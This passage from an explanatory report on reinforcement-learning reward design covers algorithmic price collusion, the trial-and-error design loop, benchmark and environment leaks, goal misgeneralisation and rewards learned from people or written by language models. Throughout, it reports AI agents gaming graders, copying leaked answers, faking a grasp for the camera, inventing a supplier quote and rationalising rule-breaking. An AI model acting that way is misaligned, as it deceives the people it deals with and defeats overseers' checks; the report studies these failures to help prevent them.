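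The difficulty is proving that there is something to fine. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and Calvano and colleagues' programs never communicated. Regulators could instead change the market so that collusion is harder to learn. The robustness tests in that study give some idea of what might help:

| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Two firms, with large random changes in demand | 70% |
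| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| An extra firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

None of these changes restored competition. Part of the fall in the gain with three firms also came from the programs having more to learn. When they explored more, the gain rose back to about 75%. Hiding past prices from the programs would do far more to restore competition, since programs without a memory priced almost competitively. In a real market, however, customers need to see prices, and rivals can look at the same web page.

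Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. If the program responded sharply to a rival's forced price cut and then gradually returned to high prices, regulators would have a reason to investigate further.

A constraint rules out certain ways of earning the reward without changing the reward itself. A ban on messages between sellers would be easy to enforce and, given the results from the double auctions, should help with language models. It would have had no effect on the Q-learning programs. A general ban on collusion would cover more cases but is harder to apply, because a high price that a firm chose independently looks the same as one that depends on a threat of punishment. Fable 5's behaviour also suggests that a model can recognise a rule and then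 produce reasons not to follow it.

Constraints differ in what they cost the firm that adopts them. A firm whose agent refuses to join a cartel can still undercut it, which in the shop example earns 5 instead of 3, at least until the others react. Refusing to lie to suppliers brings no such gain. In one of the vending simulations, a supplier matched a competing quote that Opus 5.5 had made up, and an honest rival would have kept paying the higher price. Owners may therefore forbid their agents to join cartels even if competitors don't, but a ban on lying to suppliers is more likely to last if it binds competitors too.

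## What the design work costs and how it is checked

Designers seldom get a reward or an environment right the first time, and much of their work is finding out what is wrong with a draft. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which designers propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the method that improves a neural network in many small steps.

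### The working cycle

The designers first write a reward, typically a weighted sum of several terms. They then train an agent on it and watch recordings of what the agent does. If the agent behaves oddly, they need to know whether the reward encourages that behaviour or the agent has learned badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest a test. The designers take a recording of the odd behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove the oddity, and add up the reward for both versions. If the odd version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

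In the StarCraft illustration, the reward was flawed because farming the enemy's shields earned more than winning. The network-defence agents that scored badly even on their own training reward had failed to find the better behaviour, although that reward already gave it a higher score. Rewriting the reward might still help such agents learn.

Designers can close a loophole by changing the reward, the environment or the actions available to the agent. They must then retrain the agent, because the change affects which behaviour earns the most reward. In the hide-and-seek experiment, enclosing the playground stopped the hiders from running away, but both teams then found other flaws in the simulator.

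Designers can't tell in advance which draft of a reward will work, so they may need many training runs. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View*, a language model wrote eight rewards to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. After a million training steps with each reward, the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Training is slower in wargames. At the speeds reported for the UK defence laboratory's Red agents, trying ten rewards one after another would take about a week in the simple simulator and two weeks in the detailed one.

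### Why designers need a second score

The training reward rises both when an agent gets better at its task and when it gets better at exploiting a flaw. To tell these apart, designers need a measure that the agent doesn't train on.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a suspicious benchmark result at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, and reached about 64%. That would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its results on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking. With only one benchmark, they might have taken the jump for progress. They soon found that the files supplied with each task included the project's full history of changes.

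A benchmark score can also fail to reflect how well an agent meets the intended objective. For *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers watched recordings of simulated robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with benchmark scores on simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly on assisting patients (0.36) and controlling a humanoid (0.26). Of 67 policies trained to make the humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies.

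A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Watching a recording isn't a complete check either, because a viewer can't see force. There were also only two raters, and they agreed less about whether a movement looked natural (0.54) than about whether the robot had done the task (0.83).

The second score also loses some of its value once designers use it to choose between rewards. Suppose 20 candidate rewards are equally good, and each produces an agent that succeeds half the time. If the designers test each agent on 100 episodes, chance will typically spread the results by about 5 percentage points either way, and the best of the 20 will score around 59%. On 100 fresh episodes, the same agent should score about 50%. Designers who pick a winner this way need a third set of tests to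 find out how good it is.

In strategic settings, the second score has to include results against opponents from outside the training process, so measuring it takes a lot of computation. Researchers found KataGo's weakness only when they trained a program specifically to beat it, and in the later nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took far more computing power than training the defence.

### How experts write rewards

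Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. To see what this process leads to, the researchers watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small task in hour-long sessions. Most were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so some were arguably not experts.

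The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with the learning algorithm and its settings.

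Participants could have used a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which matches the objective exactly and which all the available algorithms could learn from. Yet 97% of them added some form of shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, so a designer who tested only those layouts would have missed many of the failures.

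One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry −0.35, and being both −1. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns about 0.3 a step. Leaving lowers the agent's expected reward if the food is far away. Over nine steps, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving without becoming thirsty, and it receives −1 for every step it spends both hungry and thirsty. The agent in the corridor example pushed against the wall for the same reason.

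This participant had ranked the states sensibly but overlooked how rewards add up over time. The mistake was common in the study, where 83% of participants set rewards by judging how good each state was and only 30% mentioned accumulation.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.8 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.99 (correlation 0.07).

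That result complicates the claim that specification matters more than algorithms, because it means a reward can be good for one algorithm and bad for another. The evidence comes from a single toy problem, though, and people given more than an hour would probably have caught some of their mistakes. But few real tasks have a correct reward this simple.

### Rewards that would rather crash than park

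Knox and colleagues looked for similar mistakes in 19 published papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They examined ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. They had examined eight of those 13 in detail, and none of the eight explained which part of its reward was the objective and which was guidance.

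They then compared two simple trips, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate the total reward for both trips, and in seven of those nine, the trip with the crash earned more.

A harder test is to work out the crash rate at which driving stops earning more than parking. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre, loses $C$ for a crash and earns 0 when parked. If $C$ is 4, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 4 = 1, which is more than parking earns. If $C$ is 20, the same crash earns −15, so parking is better. But a car that crashes once every 21 kilometres still earns 21 − 20 = 1 over that distance, which is again more than parking earns. Driving earns more than parking whenever the car covers more than $C$ kilometres per crash, so a designer who will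 accept at most one crash in 100,000 kilometres has to set $C$ to 100,000.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. One reward came from a project presented as a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the others were written for research, not for cars on sale.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An agent that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly, and if the penalty is 100,000 per crash, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward then matches the objective, and the smaller early penalty is there only to help the agent learn.

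All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted the terms and weights until the agent drove satisfactorily. This probably explains why the reviewers found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed a car going in circles. It also explains why the flawed crash penalties went uncorrected. If the agent rarely has to choose between progress and safety in the simulator, its driving can look fine even when the exchange rate between them is badly wrong. Opponents make this more dangerous because they can seek out situations where the exchange rate matters, as the attacker in the guarding game did by always striking the undervalued site.

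### Prices of tasks and environments

Academic papers rarely put a price on design work, but a market has grown up around the training of language-model agents. AI companies buy environments such as copies of websites, along with tasks to attempt in them. Each task comes with a grader, a test, program or model that scores the agent's attempt. Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies:

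| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A replica of a website | $20,000 |
| A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

One interviewee gave the figure for a complex product, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gave the one for ordinary websites. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. If a $300,000 replica supported 300 tasks that cost $1,000 each, the total would be $2,000 per task.

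Interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations", so these prices partly reflect the work of repeating the working cycle. Cheap environments are often useless because, as one researcher put it, people "vibe code a buggy website", letting an AI model write it without much checking.

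Tasks also have to be of the right difficulty. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and if all of them succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. With 64 attempts and a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%.$$

At 0.1%, it would be only about 6%, and most of the computing power spent on the task would be wasted. A task also becomes less useful as the agent improves, and one interviewee suggested discarding it once the success rate reaches about 70%. Designers therefore have to keep producing new tasks throughout training. Founders described quality control as the main bottleneck, more so than finding experts to write the tasks.

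### What a bad task wastes

Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate that AI companies spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task. It comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that an attempt produces 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) at $15 per million, that the model makes 64 attempts, and that the company uses the task in five training runs:

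$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 \times 5 = \$2{,}400.$$

This was a forecast, published in August 2025, for about a year ahead. Attempts at the time averaged around 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 per task. The calculation uses $15, the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, as a measure of what a company gives up by training instead of selling the same capacity. The cost would be much lower for a company that couldn't have sold that capacity, or could have sold it only at a third of that price.

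Erdil and colleagues conclude that companies should spend a few thousand dollars on each task, since it makes no sense to run expensive training on cheap material. They work for Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they benefit if companies believe this. They are right that good tasks and computing power are each worth little without the other. But it doesn't follow that a company should spend similar amounts on both, since a $100 task with a reliable grader is a better buy than a $2,000 task that an agent can cheat on.

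Developers still spend far more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Some developers are expanding both. In September 2026, the head of the team behind MiMo, the Chinese company Xiaomi's language models, said it was scaling up computing power, training environments and the evaluation of rewards together, according to Wallstreetcn's *小米MiMo-V2.6公开强化学习训练进展*.

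### Audits of public environments

Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models later that month (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). In November, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reported that two-thirds of the training environments released for MiMo-V2.6 leaked answers through their change logs. A typical repair task gives the agent an old version of a program that still contains a bug. If the log of later changes is included, the agent can look up the programmers' fix.

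CMLKevin and Sun don't say in their post how many environments were checked, or how. The figure probably comes from an article they link to about reward hacking in MiMo by Vals AI, a company that tests models. They plan to audit environments for Chinese AI companies, so they have an interest in showing that audits are needed. A leak proves only that an agent could have found the answer. Xiaomi already knew about the general problem, since its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) has an appendix on reward hacking in SWE-Bench, a well-known set of repair tasks.

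A similar leak inflated another model's score, according to moogician, who has written about flawed benchmarks. IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but researchers found that it had copied the answer from the change log in 24.4% of its attempts. The corrected score was 76.2%. The drop was much smaller than the share of copied answers, so the model could probably have solved many of those tasks without copying. During training, however, copying would have earned the same reward as solving the problem, with less work.

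The US standards agency NIST notes that outsiders could measure the effect of this loophole on the SWE-bench leaderboard because the benchmark's organisers publish records of each attempt. NIST also describes leaks from outside the environment's own files, in tests where models searched the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When the testing company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

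*Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, reports that the makers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and also had an AI agent try to cheat on it. They still warned that flaws might remain. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that review would cost $300 per task, more than the cheapest tasks sell for.

Such a review pays for itself only if enough tasks are faulty. Suppose a faulty task wastes all $2,400 of the computing power spent on it. If one task in ten is faulty, a perfect check saves an average of $240 per task, slightly less than it costs. If two-thirds are faulty, it saves $1,600. These figures leave out the harm from what the agent learns on faulty tasks, which may be greater than the wasted computing power.

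Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models new problems whose answers were nowhere in the environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried increasingly specialised methods. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The test can't confirm this, but if Gui is right, fixing an environment doesn't undo what an agent has already learned there.

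An environment can also look sound because nobody has tried hard to cheat in it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, one model still exploited about a quarter of cases, but the other did so in fewer than 5%. An auditor who only watched the second model work normally would have concluded that the tasks were nearly safe. Telling the model to cheat reveals more of the flaws but still misses most of them.

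People can find more flaws through deliberate attacks. *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an article from Berkeley, describes near-perfect scores on several leading benchmarks, achieved without solving a single task. On one of them, sending an empty answer was enough.

None of these audits gives a failure rate for environments in general, because they cover only public environments and most of the ones AI companies train on are private. Published accounts are also incomplete. Of the 26 cases of unexpected behaviour that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 had not been properly documented before.

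Some researchers doubt that better specifications are enough. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* says that treating reward hacking purely as a specification problem gives designers little advice beyond "just make your rewards better". The company, which sells reinforcement learning services, plants a hidden reward in test environments to study when and why models discover it. Knowing that could help designers stop a training run before a hack takes over, even if they haven't found the flaw. They would still need a second score to notice the hack, because in real training they don't know in advance where the flaw is.

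### Command and control

Military users face the same design work with fewer people to do it. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, considers what would happen if the US Department of Defense used reinforcement learning to help run military operations. It focuses on broad applications, in which a long and complex process leads to a few decisions with large consequences.

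They found that the department lacks people with the right skills and struggles to keep those it has, because private companies compete for them. A broad application would also need more training data than the department may be able to supply. Moving from simulation to real flight took a lot of engineering even in air combat, which has well-understood physics and a dedicated test aircraft.

Training also becomes harder to define as an application broadens. A reward that weighs five outcomes implies ten exchange rates between pairs, such as how many vehicles a bridge is worth, and one that weighs 20 outcomes implies 190. Designers can fix all 190 with 19 independent weights, but a commander checking that the reward makes sense may have to consider many of the pairs. The number of interactions to simulate grows in the same way, since each new kind of unit can interact with all the others. Bunch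 and colleagues found published solutions to individual problems of this sort, but none that dealt with all the problems a broad military application would probably have.

They also expect people to distrust an agent that manages a process too large for any human to evaluate. That distrust seems reasonable, because nobody could provide the second score needed to detect a faulty reward.

Bunch and colleagues therefore recommend starting with smaller problems and building up. A narrow task is easier to check, and its simulator costs less to build. But its reward is likely to be a proxy for what the commander wants from the whole operation. The agent trained in the Army's OpSim simulator lost few units because it held back its vulnerable ones. That counts as success in a single battle, but a commander might have needed those units to take ground or relieve another force. A reward that covers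 only one battle can't account for those needs.

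## Whether rewards and environments are the main limit

Go, poker and many other games have exact rules and an agreed way of winning, yet strong agents for them were hard to build even with the rules written into a program, so specification isn't the main limit everywhere. The reasons for the difficulty differ from game to game.

### Games with exact rules

ELF OpenGo, a Go program modelled on AlphaZero, trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. The rules and the reward were the same, so the saving in computation came from better methods. For example, KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board, which gives it something to learn from every position without changing the reward.

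More computing power did not remove every weakness. By the time Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, its training had used nearly 30 times as much computation as that 19-day run, but the ring trick still beat it.

Poker adds hidden information. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player can bet another $100. The player's card is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and the opponent can't see it. An opponent who calls the bet gains $200 against a bluff and loses $100 against a winner. If the player always bets with the winner and bluffs with half the losers, a third of the bets are bluffs, and calling earns

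$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 200 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 100 = 0.$$

If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should always call, and every bluff loses $100. The value of betting with a losing card therefore depends on how the player would have acted with a winning one. In chess, a program can evaluate a move by the resulting position, without considering what it would have done in other positions.

Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player poker in 2017, used around 15 million core hours to develop its strategy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). Two years later, Pluribus beat professionals in the much larger six-player game after 12,400 core hours. Its designers mainly credit a new search method, which looks a few moves ahead and allows for several ways each player might continue. Brown and Sandholm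 (2019) estimate in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this method cut the computing required by a factor of at least 100,000. They could not measure the effect directly because testing each improvement against people would have cost too much.

Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, hides far more information than poker. It allows over 10³³ arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in two-player Texas hold'em. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's program DeepNash, which reached the top three on a large online platform, though the best human players remained stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, which beat the most successful player in the game's history by 15 wins to 1, with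 4 draws. Its training used about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and 1/30 of its practice games.

The main change was in how Ataraxos learned. A penalty discourages the agent from becoming predictable too soon. Training starts with a strong penalty and large policy updates, then reduces both together. When the researchers reduced the penalty too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

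Exploration was the obstacle in Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory and win by capturing the enemy's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent on wins and losses alone for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent, which had copied expert games and used potential-based reward shaping, reached only the top 25.

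The new agent still could not start training on the full game, because an untrained player almost never finds the enemy base. The researchers first placed the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart, then moved them further apart in stages as the agent improved, up to the normal distance of at least 17. They also wrote a simulator that ran 78 times faster than the previous one on the same hardware. To check it, they replayed 10,000 real games and found that every square matched on every turn.

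These results count against the strong form of the bottleneck claim, at least for games. With the rules and objective fixed, better algorithms produced large gains, sometimes with far less computing power. But fast simulators contributed to both of the recent results, so a slow simulator can hold an agent back even if it is accurate. Sokota and colleagues limit their optimism to problems with "fast, accurate simulators".

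### When a correct reward teaches the wrong goal

Even with a correct reward, an agent may not learn to pursue what the reward measures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

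In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike a reward-hacking agent, it also scores badly on the specified reward.

Another of their agents earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training environments had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A wargame agent trained only in battles where fuel is scarce might similarly learn to hoard it.

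An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about other players. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and ignored the signs that it was losing points. In a contest, an opponent could exploit this habit.

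Whether this counts as a specification failure depends on what the specification includes. The CoinRun reward was correct, but the designers also chose training levels that didn't distinguish reaching the coin from running to the right. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward.

However, the training levels don't determine which of two possible goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes. Designers would have had trouble predicting either result.

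Brown and Young also trained agents to seek one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Designers usually revise a reward and train again. If they continue with the same agent, it may keep part of the old goal, but starting afresh takes more training. The evidence comes from small mazes, so it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to larger agents.

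A better environment model could make an agent's behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using an environment model and a biased estimate of the reward. If the environment model improves and the reward estimate doesn't, the agent becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Learning the reward from people

If writing a reward is so difficult, designers could try to learn one from people's judgements. Christiano and colleagues introduced a widely used method in 2017, which Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, briefly summarise. People look at pairs of the agent's attempts and choose the better one. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent trains on it. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer attempt A to attempt B is

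$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R$ is the total learned reward for an attempt. If A's total is higher by 1, people should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The program therefore infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose one side. That may not match how much the difference matters. Everyone would agree that losing a truck is worse than losing nothing, and that losing a bridge is too, but those choices alone don't show how many trucks a bridge is worth.

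In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. People could judge only what the camera showed, and the robot learned to appear to grasp the object by holding its claw between the object and the camera. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models, where feedback on answers made the models better at convincing people that the answers were right without making them right more often.

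People may also reject a good strategy because it is unfamiliar. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver recalls that when AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win. If AlphaGo had been learning from those players' preferences, it might have learned to avoid the move.

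Abboud and Gal replace the human judge with a program that ranks attempts by a sparse reward the designers have already written, then learns a dense reward that gives the same ranking. In cooperative path-finding tasks, this helped agents learn with less practice, though agents that explored too little could fall into repetitive behaviour. Abboud and Gal also prove that, in environments without chance, two rewards that rank all attempts in the same order give each agent the same best responses.

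That condition is a serious restriction in strategic settings, because an opponent who randomises brings chance into the environment. The reward must then reflect how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. In the guarding game, the possible outcomes rank the same whether site A is worth 3 or 9 times as much as site B, but the best defence guards A 75% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

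Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the handwritten reward but treats it as evidence about what the designers want. The agent asks which true rewards $R$ could have led sensible designers to write the reward $\tilde R$ for the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(R \mid \tilde R, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde R \mid R, \tilde M)\, P(R).$$

Suppose the designers penalised a robot for walking on grass but left lava out of the reward because the training maps had none. The reward would work equally well on those maps whether the designers were indifferent to lava or wanted the robot to avoid it. The reward doesn't indicate which, so the agent can plan for the worse possibility and avoid lava.

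Someone still has to supply the candidate rewards, including one that penalises lava, and describe the environment the designers had in mind. The method also relies on caution, which an opponent can exploit. If a network defender avoided every unfamiliar situation, an attacker could paralyse it by repeatedly creating them.

### Rewards and environments written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as a computer program. Eureka, a system from NVIDIA, gives a model the environment's code and a description of the task. The model writes a batch of candidate rewards, and the system trains an agent on each one. It then summarises the results, and the model uses the summary to write a better batch. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Text2Reward, a similar system that can also use people's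 comments on failures, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

The experts may not have been hard to beat, since most reward design is trial and error and Eureka runs many more trials than they do. According to *MLREF*, its standard setting is five rounds of 16 candidates, which makes 80 training runs. The Generals.io agent needed 28 GPU-days for one run, so a search of that size would have taken 2,240 GPU-days. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids such runs by having a language model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt. This is faster and cheaper, but does worse on tasks that benefit from extensive reinforcement learning.

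Eureka also needs a way to identify the best candidate. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes the system's inability to define good performance on its own as a serious limitation. *RDA* (2026), a later system, gives a model recordings of the agent as well as the numbers, which should help it detect odd behaviour. But the prompt it describes for Eureka still points the model to a success condition in the environment's code. Designers can write such a condition in a line or two for a robot that opens a drawer, but they don't know how to write one for a crisis plan.

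Language models can redesign environments in a similar way. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to guide several agents across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round, the model reviewed its failures and chose the settings for the next: how many maps of each size to use, how many holes they should have, and how often an agent would have to wait for another. The model trained with only two agents but was tested with more. The table shows how often it produced a valid plan.

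| Model | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| Trained with randomly chosen settings | 40% | 27% | 15% |
| Trained with settings it chose itself | 52% | 33% | 19% |

The redesigned environments clearly helped, but training with random settings accounted for most of the improvement. People wrote the reward, the program that generated the maps, the list of settings the model could change, and the tests. All the agents also followed one plan, so no opponent was trying to stop them.

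Other systems generate whole environments. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, found that researchers have good ways to check whether such environments are correct, but have done much less work on whether they are realistic or varied enough. They also judged existing environments poorly suited to multiple agents. Realism, variety and support for multiple agents are the properties that matter most in strategic settings.

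### Learned models and varied simulators

Designers can avoid writing an environment model by having the program learn one. MuZero's learned model has three parts. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next list. The third estimates from any list which side is winning and which moves look promising. Training adjusts all three parts so that, over several moves, their predictions match the actual results and the moves that the program's search preferred. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they help with those predictions.

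MuZero lost no playing strength by learning its model, but it practised in a perfect environment. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that people normally still define the states, actions and discount factor, and often the reward. They add that a learned model's errors accumulate so quickly that some researchers use it for fewer than ten steps at a time. Most military campaigns and price wars last longer than that, and agents can also exploit the model's errors, as they did in the imitation of Doom.

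If designers don't know which simulator is right, they can train across many. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws simulators at random and maximises the average score. The agent can then fail to learn how to handle rare but important cases. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages at least 0.99, so training may settle on that policy.

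*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that focuses on cases like the other 1%. Like PAIRED's level generator, this training selects mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a gap called regret. The corner-running mouse has no regret in most mazes but a regret of up to 1 where the cheese is elsewhere, so training will concentrate on those mazes. The paper proves that if training keeps the worst regret below ε, the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes. Maximising the average score does not guarantee this when mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. In experiments, training on regret reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

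The guarantee assumes that the set of mazes includes the revealing ones, that the reward is right in them, and that the agent can see which maze it is in. This last assumption matters in the ravine example if the designers don't know whether vehicles can cross the ravine and the agent can't find out before choosing a route. Driving straight across is worth 0.81 if the ravine is passable and 0 if it isn't, while the bridge is worth 0.35 either way.

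| Route | Average value if both cases are equally likely | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.41 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Bridge | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

An agent that maximises its average result drives into the ravine, while one that maximises its worst result takes the bridge. An agent that minimises its largest regret also drives into the ravine if it has to commit to a single route, because missing the short cut produces more regret than failing to arrive. So even after listing the possible simulators, designers have to decide how the agent should weigh them. If the mission can't be allowed to fail, they should choose the worst-case rule or penalise failure.

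### Agents that already know about the world

Language models contain some information about markets, wars and board games before reinforcement learning starts. Given the rules of an unfamiliar game, they can make sensible moves without practice, so designers don't need to reward each useful step. Designers can also change the goal by editing a sentence instead of training a new agent.

Practice in a suitable environment can still matter more than general knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' three-agent test, GPT-5.4 produced valid plans 33% of the time and Kimi-K2.5, the best of the large models they tried, 46%. Their small model reached 52% after training. Much stronger models have come out since and may well have closed that gap. The result is also weak evidence about games with opponents.

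Pretraining also fills gaps in the instructions, in ways designers may not want. In the vending-machine simulations, some models proposed cartels and others refused to join them, although their instructions didn't mention cartels. A model that understands what people usually want needs fewer explicit rules, but its designers have less control over how it fills the gaps.

Developers still need a grader when they train these models further. Barber and Denain quote a researcher who points out that many solutions to a programming task may pass the tests, but some make better engineering choices. A grader that only runs the tests gives all of these solutions the same score. Developers can instead have the model imitate one good attempt, which Barber and Denain say is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but hard to grade reliably. Imitation is less useful when designers want a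 strategy that nobody has found yet.

Dharna and colleagues argue that pretraining hasn't solved faulty rewards and missing constraints, and can make them worse because pretrained models are so capable. The low cheating rates of some models in late 2026 suggest that careful training can reduce the problem considerably. Pretraining therefore removes some of the work of specification, especially spelling out common sense, and moves much of the rest to instructions and graders, but it doesn't supply realistic opponents to practise against.

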